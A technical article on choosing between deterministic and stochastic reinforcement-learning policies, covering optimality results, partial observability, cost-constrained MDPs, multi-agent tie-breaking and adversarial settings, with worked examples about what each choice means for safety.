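# Deterministic and stochastic policies in reinforcement learning: choosing between them and checking the result for safety

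## What deterministic and stochastic policies are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same input. A stochastic policy assigns a probability to each possible action and picks one at random using those probabilities, so the same input can lead to different actions. Engineers use both, often at different stages of one project, and the choice affects how the agent learns, how others can test it and how it behaves in use. The effect on safety is easy to misjudge, because a deterministic policy may still surprise observers and do harm.

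### The decision process and a small example

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′|s, a) of moving to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Definitions vary slightly. For example, OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of its reinforcement learning tutorial, adds a distribution over starting states and introduces the discount factor in the definition of return instead. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

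Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses a world of five cells in a column. The agent can move up or down through the three middle cells, and a run ends when it enters either end cell. Entering the bottom cell brings a reward of 1; nothing else brings any. The return is the sum of rewards over the run, with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in the uppermost middle cell and goes straight down receives rewards of 0, 0 and then 1, for a return of 0.9² = 0.81. If the agent instead goes down with probability 0.9 and up with probability 0.1 at every step, it reaches the rewarding cell in about 89% of runs and the wrong end in the rest, and its expected return falls to about 0.69. Randomness only lowers the expected return here, and every finite MDP has at least one optimal deterministic policy.

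The policy and its environment together form a closed loop, since each action changes what the policy sees next. Once a designer fixes the policy, no choices remain open, and what is left is an ordinary random process, the induced Markov chain. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, obtain its transition probabilities by weighting each action's effects by the chance that the policy takes that action:

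P(s′|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) p(s′|s, a)

In their worked example, the policy chooses "up" in the first state with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to the second state with probability 0.2, so the chain moves from the first state to the second with probability 0.06. Safety questions concern this chain. The same policy induces a different chain in a different environment, so a guarantee for one chain does not carry over to the other.

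### From one action to a distribution over actions

A deterministic policy is a function from states to actions, written a = μ(s). A stochastic policy is a function from states to probability distributions over actions, written π(a|s). A deterministic policy is the special case of a stochastic policy in which π(a|s) is 1 for the action μ(s) and 0 for all others. In practice the input is often an observation that leaves out part of the state, though OpenAI warns that it is usually still written as s. A policy that uses only the current observation is called memoryless.

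Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. For a finite set of actions it is H = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s). It is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. For two actions, the maximum is one bit.

For discrete actions the usual stochastic policy is a softmax. A neural network computes a score zₐ for each action, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

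π(a|s) = exp(zₐ/τ) / Σ_b exp(z_b/τ)

The temperature τ controls how random the choice is. Murphy uses estimated rewards as the scores and gives an example where two actions with scores of 4 and 6 have probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88 at temperature 1. The same formula gives the other rows here.

| Temperature | Action scored 4 | Action scored 6 | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| toward 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
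| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.99 |

Murphy compares the softmax with a cruder rule, ε-greedy, which takes the highest-scoring action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random among all of them. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the worse action has probability 0.05 whether the scores are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9. The softmax at temperature 1 gives the worse action probability 0.45 in the first case and about 0.0003 in the second. If a low score marks a dangerous action, that difference matters a good deal, though even at 0.0003 the softmax would choose the dangerous action about once in 3,000 draws.

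For continuous actions, such as a steering angle or the torque on a joint, the usual form is a Gaussian. The network outputs a mean action μ(s), the policy has a standard deviation σ for each component of the action, and the agent computes

a = μ(s) + σ ⊙ z

where z is a vector of standard normal noise and ⊙ multiplies component by component. Some implementations make σ a function of the state, while others learn a single set of values for all states. Suppose the mean steering angle is 2 degrees and σ is 0.5 degrees. About 95% of draws then fall between 1 and 3 degrees. Setting z to zero leaves the deterministic policy a = μ(s). (Entropy behaves differently here: for a continuous distribution it falls without limit as σ shrinks, so zero no longer marks certainty.)

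A softmax policy gives every action some probability at any temperature above zero, and a Gaussian policy has infinite tails, so neither rules out any action completely. To guarantee that an action never happens, a designer has to remove it from the list of actions, clip the range, or add some other barrier.

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, is also a stochastic policy. Its action is the next token, a word or a piece of one, and its state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this process is unusual because its transitions are deterministic. The next state is the old text plus the new token, so all the randomness comes from the policy. In the version described in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the reward is zero until the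 model produces the token that ends the response, and then the whole response gets a single score. Temperature works as in the table. As it goes to zero, sampling reduces to taking the most likely token at each step (*Large Language Models*, 2026).

That description applies to a single answer to a single prompt. In a conversation, the user's replies are part of the environment, and Murphy counts them as a source of randomness. Web search results are another source of randomness in the environment. A chatbot at temperature zero can therefore have very different conversations after the same opening line.

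### Where variation comes from

The policy's random choice of actions is only one possible reason that two runs of an agent differ. The environment may also be random, for example when a wheel slips or another driver brakes. Training depends on random numbers too, which software generates from a starting value called the seed. The seed determines the network's initial weights, the exploratory actions during learning and the order of the training data, so a different seed yields a different finished policy. Many operations on graphics processors can also return slightly different results each time they run on the same inputs.

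Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these effects separately. They trained agents for 20 million steps on the Atari game Breakout with deep Q-learning, a method in which a neural network learns to estimate the return of each action. First they fixed every source of variation, and five training runs gave identical scores throughout. Then they freed one source at a time, again with five runs each, and compared the spread of final scores, as a standard deviation relative to the mean:

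- different initial weights: 44%
- a random game, which repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time: 38%
- different exploratory actions in training: 17%
- uncontrolled arithmetic on the graphics processor: 12%

The ranking is tentative because five runs are few and the researchers could not establish statistically that initial weights produce more variance than exploration does. The experiment is useful here because every trained agent took its best-rated action at every step of testing, so none of the spread came from randomly drawn actions during testing.

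A deterministic policy removes the randomness of sampling actions but leaves other sources of randomness in place. Nagarajan and colleagues note that in a deterministic game, 100 plays of such a policy from one starting point give 100 identical games, so they had to start each test game from a different position to get new information from it. This repeatability does not carry over between training runs, because two deterministic policies trained from different seeds are different functions. A team that tests one and then deploys a retrained copy is therefore deploying an untested policy.

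### Repeatable, predictable and safe

A run is repeatable if replaying its recorded inputs produces the same result. Behaviour is predictable if an observer can forecast it. An agent is safe if it avoids the states and actions that its designers must not allow. These properties often occur together, but none implies another.

Suppose a racing program with a deterministic policy crashes at the same bend on every lap of a simulated track. Its behavior is perfectly repeatable but unsafe. Before the first lap, nobody could have predicted the crash from the network's millions of weights. After one lap, anyone can predict the crash at that bend, but not necessarily how the program will drive on another track.

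A cleaning robot that wobbles at random as it heads for a staircase with no barrier takes a different path on every run, but anyone watching can tell that it will fall down the stairs. Its behaviour is predictable in the respect that matters, but not repeatable or safe. A robot that wanders at random around an empty, fenced yard is safe if it is too light and slow to damage anything, even though nobody can predict where it will be in a minute and it will take a different route tomorrow.

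The entropy rate of an agent's trajectories is a better measure of predictability than the entropy of its policy. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023) uses the entropy rate for this reason. It is roughly the average new uncertainty that each step adds about where the agent goes. A delivery robot with a deterministic policy has zero policy entropy, but its path is hard to predict if it cuts through a crowded market, where it has to react to every passer-by. The same robot is easy to predict on an empty side street. A low entropy rate means that someone with full knowledge of the system could forecast what the agent will do, but a human bystander might not be able to. The racing program on its simulated track has an entropy rate of zero, and its first crash still came as a surprise.

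Making a policy deterministic makes its choices repeatable, but not necessarily safer. Gross and Spieker trained a stochastic policy to steer around two moving obstacles on a grid where the agent sometimes slips and stays put. They then computed the probability of a collision within 100 steps, both for the policy as trained and for a deterministic version that always took the most likely action. Rounded to two decimal places, the probability was 0.84 in both cases.

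### How small probabilities add up over a run

The probability of a whole run is a product. It multiplies the probability of the starting state by two factors for every step, one from the policy and one from the environment:

P(run) = p(s₀) × Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)

Suppose a policy takes its most likely action 99% of the time in every state, and that the starting state is fixed and the environment is deterministic, so the policy is the only source of randomness. The most likely sequence of 100 actions then has probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so nearly two in three runs depart from it somewhere. Over 500 steps, the probability of the most likely sequence drops below 1%. An inspector who watches only that sequence therefore misses most of what the policy will do, even though the policy looks almost deterministic.

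The same arithmetic governs rare failures. If each step carries a probability p of an unsafe action, the chance of at least one in T independent steps is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

For p = 0.1% and T = 1,000, this comes to about 63%. To keep the risk over those 1,000 steps at 1%, p would have to be about 0.001%.

Independence is a strong assumption that real runs often break, because danger tends to cluster in particular states. For example, a car may face little risk for a thousand steps on an empty road and then high risk for three. If each step has a 0.1% overall chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe step in 1,000 could be anywhere from 0.1%, when the unsafe steps all fall in the same 0.1% of runs, to 100%, when no run has more than one. The formula is exact when each step has probability p of being unsafe given that no earlier step was unsafe.

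The per-step risk p can also come from the environment rather than from the policy's random choice of action. In Gross and Spieker's grid, the deterministic agent collides because the obstacles move and the floor is slippery, and a constant risk of about 1.8% per step would produce the same 0.84. The risk stops compounding only when the environment is deterministic too. The agent then follows a single path from each starting state, so it fails either on every run from that state or on none.

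## Deciding whether the task needs random actions

Randomness only lowered the expected return in Murphy's column of cells, and in a very wide class of tasks it can't improve on the best deterministic policy. If a finite MDP has a discount factor below 1, the agent sees the full state, and the designer wants only the highest expected return, then there is a deterministic, memoryless policy that is optimal from every starting state. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms* that no policy does better, even if it randomises or uses the whole history of the run. Random actions may still help the agent while it learns, but the finished policy doesn't need them.

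### Why a mixture cannot beat the best action

Write Q*(s, a) for the action value, meaning the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. An agent that draws its action at random in s and then acts optimally earns an average of these values, and an average never exceeds the largest number in it:

Σₐ π(a|s) Q*(s, a) ≤ maxₐ Q*(s, a)

If two actions are worth 4 and 6, a fair coin earns 5, and no weighting of the two earns more than 6.

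*The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes on reinforcement learning theory, extends the argument from a single step to a whole run. For any policy, even one that uses history, and any distribution of starting states, there is a memoryless policy with the same expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair. The expected return depends only on these discounted counts, so memory can't increase it. Suppose the agent takes the action with the highest Q* for k steps and collects the best possible value from then on. It still gets the best possible expected return, however large k is. As k grows, discounting shrinks the contribution from later steps towards zero, so the policy that always takes the highest-valued action also achieves that return.

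Two actions can tie for the highest value. According to the notes, ties are easy to produce by adding a duplicate of some action to every state. A policy that chooses randomly among tied actions is also optimal, so the theorem shows that randomness is unnecessary, not that it is harmful.

Finding the optimal policy also takes little computation. A problem with 20 states and 4 actions has about a trillion deterministic policies, but dynamic programming does not need to compare them one by one. It computes each state's value from the values of its successors, and its running time grows only polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and 1/(1 − γ).

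The proof relies on the agent seeing the state, on there being a single sum to maximise, and on one decision-maker acting in an environment with fixed probabilities. Random actions can earn their place when one of these conditions fails. (An opponent who adapts to the agent breaks the last of them.)

### States that look alike

An agent whose sensors do not reveal the full state faces a partially observable MDP. In *Lecture 7* of a Stanford course, Brunskill (2023) illustrates the difficulty with a corridor of five cells in a row, with treasure below the middle cell and a trap below each end cell. The agent senses only the walls around it, so cells 2 and 4, which both have walls to the north and south, produce the same observation. Yet the agent should go east from cell 2 and west from cell 4. The other three cells each produce a distinct observation, so the agent can go down from the middle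 cell and back towards the middle from either end.

A deterministic memoryless policy has to make the same move in cells 2 and 4. If that move is east, an agent that starts in cell 2 reaches the treasure in two steps, but an agent that starts in cell 4 moves to cell 5, returns to cell 4, sees the same pair of walls, and repeats the loop forever. If the move is west, the agent that starts in cell 2 gets stuck instead.

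Now let the agent go east with probability p whenever it sees the pair of walls. From cell 2 it either succeeds in two steps or spends two steps going to cell 1 and back, after which it is where it began. The average number of steps T₂ therefore satisfies

T₂ = 2 + (1 − p)T₂, so T₂ = 2/p

and by the same reasoning the average from cell 4 is 2/(1 − p).

| Probability of going east | Average steps from cell 2 | Average steps from cell 4 |
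|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 20 |
| 1 | 2 | never arrives |

An agent that knew which cell it was in would need two steps from either side. The coin flip keeps the agent from looping forever, but it doubles the average time and sets no upper limit on the number of steps. At p = 0.5, about one run in a thousand takes more than 20 steps.

The policy needs more than a little randomness. Brunskill warns that methods which learn action values and then act on them produce nearly deterministic policies, which leave the agent wandering the corridor for a long time. An ε-greedy agent that takes the less favoured of the two moves with probability 0.05 needs 40 steps on average from the wrong side.

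The policy also has to be random only in the cells where randomness helps. At p = 0.5 the agent visits an end cell, which is directly above a trap, once per run on average. If the policy moves down 1% of the time there, about 1% of runs end in a trap. An agent that could tell cell 2 from cell 4 would avoid the end cells.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, showed that the loss from a deterministic memoryless policy has no upper limit. Their example has two states that look the same and two actions. In each state one action pays R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action pays −R and leaves it where it is. The action that pays in one state is the action that loses in the other. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, their formulas give these returns:

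| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| sees the state and always picks the paying action | 10 |
| alternates between the two actions | 10 or 8, depending on the start |
| flips a fair coin at every step | 0 on average |
| always takes the same action | −8 or −10, depending on the start |

All the gaps scale with R, so a designer can make them as large as desired. The coin beats any fixed action by a wide margin, but alternation beats the coin by as much again. Alternation requires the agent to remember its last action, but it involves no randomness.

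Memory also removes the need for random actions in the corridor. An agent with one bit of memory can go west in the look-alike cells until it has seen the west end, and east from then on. It reaches the treasure in two steps from cell 4 and four steps from cell 2. Its average of three steps beats the random policy's average of four, and no run takes more than four steps. The random policy was the best memoryless policy, but it was compensating for information the agent had received and not kept.

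More generally, an agent can keep a running estimate of how likely each hidden state is, given everything it has observed, and treat that estimate as its state. The task is then fully observed again (though no longer finite), and the argument about averages applies at each step. Singh and colleagues objected that such estimates rest on strong assumptions, such as knowing the number of hidden states in advance, and that they need a lot of computation and data. Williams and Singh (1998), in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, called memory-based methods "notoriously expensive". These objections matter less now that agents routinely hold memory in a recurrent network or, like a language model, read the whole record at every step. They still matter for a small controller with a fixed memory and a tight time limit.

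Finding a good memoryless policy is harder without full information. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites a proof by Littman that finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows polynomially with its size. The same paper notes that memoryless policies often do fairly well in practice. There also isn't always a single best policy. Singh and colleagues show that a change that helps from one observation can hurt from another, whereas the optimal policy of a fully observed MDP is best from every state. In the corridor, if four runs in five begin in cell 2, the best probability of going east is 2/3, with an average of 3.6 steps. If every run begins there, the best policy is deterministic. A probability tuned on one mix of starting points can therefore be wrong for a deployment with a different mix.

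### A budget for average cost

Designers often want high reward subject to a limit on something else, such as energy used, wear on a machine or time spent too close to people. The standard model is the constrained MDP, for which Altman's monograph of 1999 is the usual reference. Each step brings a cost c as well as a reward, and the designer looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that keep the expected total cost within a budget d:

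maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Random actions can increase reward when expected cost is limited, even in a problem with a single decision. Suppose a risky action has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, a safe action has a reward of 4 and no cost, and the expected cost must not exceed 0.2. A deterministic policy must take the safe action, for a reward of 4. A policy that takes the risky action with probability q has an expected cost of q and an expected reward of 4 + 6q. The limit allows q = 0.2, which gives an expected reward of 5.2.

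The mixture's average reward still cannot exceed the largest reward. But the action with the largest reward is over budget, and the mixture is not, because the budget applies to average cost. The average is 0.2, but no single run has that cost. Four runs in five have a cost of zero, and the rest have a cost of five times the budget.

A budget requires little randomness. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves that a problem with M cost limits has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With one limit, this policy chooses randomly between two actions in at most one state and is deterministic everywhere else. Similarly, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) shows that K limits on long-run average cost never require randomness in more than K states. A single energy budget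 therefore does not explain why a robot would act at random in thousands of states.

Here too, an agent with memory does not need to choose at random. The 1989 paper also shows that, with a single limit, a policy that rotates through its options is optimal. In the example, an agent that counted its runs could take the risky action on every fifth run and the safe one on the rest, with the same average reward of 5.2 and average cost of 0.2. An inspector would know in advance which runs would incur the cost, but anyone standing next to the machine on those runs would be no safer.

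### Whether a limit on the average is a safety guarantee

An average is the right measure for some quantities, such as electricity use, because a run that uses less offsets one that uses more on the bill. A run without injuries does not offset an injury in another run, so a designer who applies the same formula to injuries gets a guarantee about the long-run average but not about any particular person's safety.

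Several papers from 2026 make this point about the standard model. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the usual constraint and states that it does not guarantee a cost within budget on every run. The paper also proves that, with high probability, the learning procedure selects only policies whose expected cost is within budget. A single run of such a policy may still go far over budget, though the result is easy to misread as a promise about individual runs.

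*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives an example with a cost budget of 25. A policy has zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost of 10 is within the budget, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. If costs cannot be negative, up to a quarter of all episodes could have a cost of 100 without the mean exceeding 25. The usual training method multiplies cost by a penalty weight and raises that weight when the estimated mean exceeds the budget, so it does not distinguish between policies with the same mean cost. According to the paper, when the method is used with neural networks, it does not guarantee even that the mean stays within the budget.

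There is a good reply, which is to choose the cost so that its average is a probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works this out for a run that passes through T + 1 states and a designer who will accept a probability δ of ever entering an unsafe one. Each unsafe state costs 1 − δ/(T+1), and each safe state costs −δ/(T+1). If N is the number of unsafe states in the run, the total cost is N − δ. Without discounting, keeping the expected total at or below zero therefore means that

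P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] ≤ δ

The first inequality holds because N is at least 1 in every run that enters an unsafe state, so a limit on an average implies a limit on the probability of a violation. With discounting, the bound can fail by a margin of order δT(1 − γ), which is not negligible when runs are long, but a stricter constant in the cost fixes this. The method is conservative and can rule out acceptable policies. Suppose δ is 1%, and one run in 200 enters the unsafe region and stays for ten steps. The probability of a violation is 0.5%, which is acceptable, but the expected number of unsafe states is 0.05, so the policy fails the constraint.

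I would therefore not dismiss average limits altogether.

They are useful when the cost counts the event to avoid and the budget is a probability the designer would defend openly. In the example above, a budget of 0.2 would then mean accepting harm in one run out of five.

A designer who cannot accept that needs a different kind of limit. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, distinguishes limits on expected cost from two stricter kinds. An almost-sure limit requires the total cost to stay within budget on every run that has any chance of happening. An anytime limit requires the running total to stay within budget at every moment of every such run. These differ when costs can be negative. A car with 50 litres of fuel that needs 60 before it can take on 30 more has a final total of only 30, but it runs dry on the way. Between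 the average and the almost-sure limit lies the chance constraint, which caps the probability of going over budget. Applied to the risky and safe actions, with the same budget of 0.2, the limits give different answers:

| Limit | Largest probability of the risky action | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| expected cost at most 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| at most a 5% chance of a cost above 0.2 | 0.05 | 4.3 |
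| cost at most 0.2 on every run | 0 | 4 |

In the last row, randomness no longer has an advantage. This holds beyond the example, because randomness helps only when the designer allows some runs to exceed the limit. When the limit applies to every run, the designer can add the cost so far to the state and remove every action that might lead to exceeding the limit. The result is an ordinary MDP, which has an optimal deterministic policy.

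*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, similarly pairs constrained MDPs with limits on expected cost, and shields with the requirement that the agent never leave a safe set of states. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two, because a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. It adds a safety filter that checks each action against a threshold based on the budget and the time remaining.

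### Finding a deterministic policy under a budget

Some designers will want a deterministic policy even where a random one earns more. This choice lowers the reward, from 5.2 to 4 in the example, and makes the best policy harder to compute. Without a budget, the agent can choose an action in each state separately once it knows the values of the successor states. A budget makes these choices depend on each other, because whatever the agent uses in one state is unavailable in another. A linear program can still find the best stochastic policy efficiently, because such a policy can take a risky action only some of the time. A deterministic policy must either always take a risky action in a given state or never take it, so 30 such choices give about a billion combinations.

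Feinberg (2000), in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, proved that the problem is NP-hard by showing that it includes the Hamiltonian cycle problem as a special case, which is to find a round trip through a network that visits every node exactly once.

Finding an exact answer is NP-hard, but McMahan found a way to approximate one. The method searches for the lowest-cost policy that earns a required amount of reward, rather than the highest-reward policy within a budget. The agent's state includes the reward it still has to earn, and each action splits that requirement among the possible next states. Rounding the requirements keeps their number manageable. The rounding affects only reward, so the policy loses a little reward but stays within budget. The method runs in polynomial time for limits on expected cost, almost-sure limits and anytime limits,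 provided that the task is finite and has only one such limit. For chance constraints, even finding a good approximation is provably hard in general.

McMahan motivates this work with a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, but goes too far in calling deterministic policies inherently predictable. The method's own policies depend on a hidden running requirement, so a bystander could see the car do different things in the same place at different times.

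In continuous tasks the conflict can disappear, because deterministic policies can sometimes achieve every combination of expected reward and expected cost that stochastic policies can. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) relies on a result that this is true when no single state has a positive probability, either at the start or after any action. Smooth physical noise, such as gusts of wind, usually ensures that a task meets this condition.

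In the example of the risky and safe actions, suppose the agent reads a thermometer with unlimited precision before it chooses, and takes the risky action only when the reading falls in a band with probability 0.2. The policy is a fixed function of its input, earns 5.2, and has an expected cost of 0.2. The randomness now comes from the thermometer reading instead of the policy. One run in five still incurs the full cost, so switching to a deterministic policy has not improved safety.

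Rozada and colleagues also give an algorithm for learning such policies, which they tested on robot navigation and fluid control. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, list its weaknesses. The algorithm handles only one constraint and relies on noise in the environment to explore. The number of samples needed for its guarantee also grows as ε⁻¹⁸, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies the number by about 262,000. Montenegro and colleagues instead train a stochastic policy and remove the noise afterwards.

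### Identical agents that must break a tie

Two identical delivery robots meet at a doorway wide enough for one. Both see the same thing, a doorway with a robot on the far side, and each can go or wait. If they run the same deterministic policy, either both go and collide, or both wait and face the same choice again. Memory, which solved the corridor problem, doesn't help here because robots with identical histories also have identical memories.

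A random draw breaks the symmetry. If each robot goes with probability q, exactly one goes with probability 2q(1 − q), which is largest at q = 0.5. But both go with probability q², and the chance that the standoff ends in a collision is

q² / (q² + 2q(1 − q)) = q/(2 − q)

At q = 0.5, the chance that the standoff ends in a clash is one in three. At q = 0.1, it falls to about 5%, and the standoff lasts about five rounds on average. At q = 0.01, it is about 0.5%, with an average of 50 rounds. Where a clash is harmless, as when two radios transmit at once and have to try again, a designer can choose q to end the standoff quickly. For heavy robots, every value of q above zero leaves some risk of a collision.

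It is better to make the robots different. If each has a serial number and can read the other's, the rule "lower number goes first" determines the order in one round with no collisions. This agrees with the optimality theorem, because a single controller for both robots could send one through and hold the other back. The robots needed randomness because both had to apply the same rule to the same input.

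If the designer relies on random draws, the robots need different seeds. Two identical robots that share a seed and have made the same number of draws will make the same choice every time and stay stuck.

### Questions for the designer

A finished policy needs random actions only if the answer to at least one of these questions points that way.

- Do any two situations look the same to the agent but call for different actions? If so, can another sensor or some memory tell them apart?
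- Does the cost limit apply to the average, to the probability of a violation, or to every run? Randomness cannot raise the reward under a limit on every run, once the agent keeps track of the cost so far.
- What happens to people or equipment on a run that bears the full cost, and how often would that be acceptable?
- Does the environment already supply enough noise for a deterministic policy to match a random one?
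- Will copies of the agent meet, and can they tell themselves apart?
- Could anyone gain by guessing the agent's next action?

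## Deciding what an opponent could gain from a predictable policy

The theorem showing that random actions are unnecessary no longer applies once an opponent adapts to the agent. A deterministic policy can then lose every time if the opponent can exploit knowing the next action. Predictability does no harm when nobody can exploit it, and it often helps, for example by letting pedestrians tell what a car is about to do.

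### Rock-paper-scissors and the minimax guarantee

Score a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. A player who always shows rock loses every round to an opponent who knows it. Suppose the player shows rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Constant paper beats the rock, ties with the paper and loses to the scissors, so the player's average per round is

0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = −0.25

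If the player chooses each move with probability one third, every reply wins, ties and loses equally often, so the average payoff is zero.

A probability distribution over actions is called a mixed strategy in game theory, and a single certain action a pure strategy. If u(a, b) is the player's payoff when the player chooses a and the opponent chooses b, the most the player can guarantee on average is

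v = max_π min_b Σₐ π(a) u(a, b)

The inner minimum represents an opponent who knows π and picks the most damaging reply. The outer maximum is reached by the π for which that reply does the least damage. When one player's gain is the other's loss and both have finitely many actions, the opponent can also hold the player down to v, by the minimax theorem, so v is the value of the game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) defines a policy's exploitability as the amount by which a best-responding opponent beats this value. Exploitability is 1 for constant rock, 0.25 for the rock-heavy mix and 0 for the even mix.

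The guarantee has a price. The even mix earns nothing from an opponent who always shows rock, while constant paper would win every round.

Against an opponent, a player's moves must be hard to predict as well as correctly proportioned. A player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors shows each a third of the time, but loses every round once the opponent spots the cycle. Rotation could replace random draws under a limit on average cost because nobody was trying to guess whose turn came next. Random numbers from software have a similar weakness, since an opponent who learns the program and its seed can compute every move in advance.

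A stochastic policy with badly chosen probabilities can be worse than a deterministic one. Suppose a guard can watch one of two doors. An attack causes a loss of 3 through door A or 1 through door B if the door is unwatched, and no loss if it is watched. Always watching door A limits the loss to 1, but watching each door half the time allows an expected loss of 1.5 from an attack through door A.

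| Guard's policy | Average loss if the attacker uses A | Average loss if the attacker uses B |
|---|---|---|
| always watch A | 0 | 1 |
| toss a fair coin | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| watch A three times in four | 0.75 | 0.75 |

An attacker who knows the policy picks the larger number in each row. A guard who flips a fair coin then loses more than one who never moves, and only a guard who uses the weighted mix loses less than both.

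### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport used to alternate their vehicle checkpoints, so a checkpoint used one day would be off the next. In August 2007 they began a trial of ARMOR, a program that draws the schedule at random, and in November they extended it to patrols with dogs.

The program described in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) sets the probabilities by treating the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a mixed strategy and a follower observes that strategy before choosing a response.

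1. For every combination of checkpoints and every road an attacker might use, the model contains one payoff for the police and another for the attacker. These depend on the damage an attack by that road would do and on the chance of catching the attacker, which falls as traffic grows.
2. The payoffs differ by type of attacker, and each type has a probability, such as 20% for a well-financed group and 80% for an amateur.
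3. A solver finds the mix with the highest expected payoff for the police, given that each type of attacker knows the mix and replies in its own interest.
4. The program draws a schedule from that mix.

In one example, the police have two checkpoints for three roads, and roads A and B matter much more than C. A likely solution covers A and B together 70% of the time, A and C 15%, and B and C 15%. Roads A and B then each have a checkpoint 85% of the time, and road C 30%. The largest real game had 784 options for the police and eight for each type of attacker, and the solver handled four attacker types within 80 seconds.

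Officers can override the draw, but if they forbid a checkpoint on road C, only one combination remains and the schedule becomes predictable. The program warns them when they force a very unlikely combination or forbid a very likely one.

In the team's calculations for one Friday, three dog units placed with ARMOR's weights scored 1.37, while six units placed uniformly at random scored −1.47. The team calculated both scores from the payoffs that ARMOR was optimising, so the comparison measures how much the weights matter if those payoffs are right, but doesn't test the payoffs themselves. Police also made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, typically over weapons in cars, though Pita and colleagues point out that this was not a controlled experiment.

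### An attacker who alters what the agent sees

Some attackers falsify the agent's observations rather than change the environment, for example by faking a GPS signal. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models an attacker who replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s), from a permitted set. The agent draws its action from π(a|ν(s)), but the next state depends on the true state s and that action.

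Their example has three states in a ring. In each, the agent can stay or move on to the next. Moving pays 1 in state 1, staying pays 1 in states 2 and 3, and the other choices pay nothing. With γ = 0.99, earning 1 at every step is worth 100. The attacker may show the agent any state in place of any other, and the worst attack leaves these returns:

| Memoryless policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
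|---|---|---|---|
| best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fair coin in every state | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| any other deterministic policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first policy moves in state 1 and stays in the others, so the attacker makes every action wrong by showing state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when the agent is anywhere else. False observations have no effect on the coin flip because it doesn't depend on the observed state.

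The stochastic policy beats every deterministic policy in the table only in the narrow sense that each does worse than the coin from at least one state. Always staying is worth twice as much as the coin from states 2 and 3, and it averages 67 against the coin's 50 if runs begin in each state equally often. Zhang and colleagues also prove that under attack there may be no memoryless policy, random or not, that is best from every state. Memory helps here, as it did in the corridor. An agent that knows it starts in state 1 can collect the full 100 by moving once and then staying for good, without consulting its sensors.

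What protects the coin is that its probabilities are the same for every observation. The paper turns this into a bound. The return lost to the worst attack is at most

α × max D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)), with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × max|R|

where ŝ is any permitted false observation of s and D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. In the example α is about 19,800. Since no attack there can cost more than 100, the bound is informative only if D stays below about 0.005.

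Zhang and colleagues added a training penalty for policies whose output changes sharply between similar observations. The penalty improved robustness for one algorithm that trains stochastic policies and two that train deterministic ones, so an agent can become more robust without acting at random.

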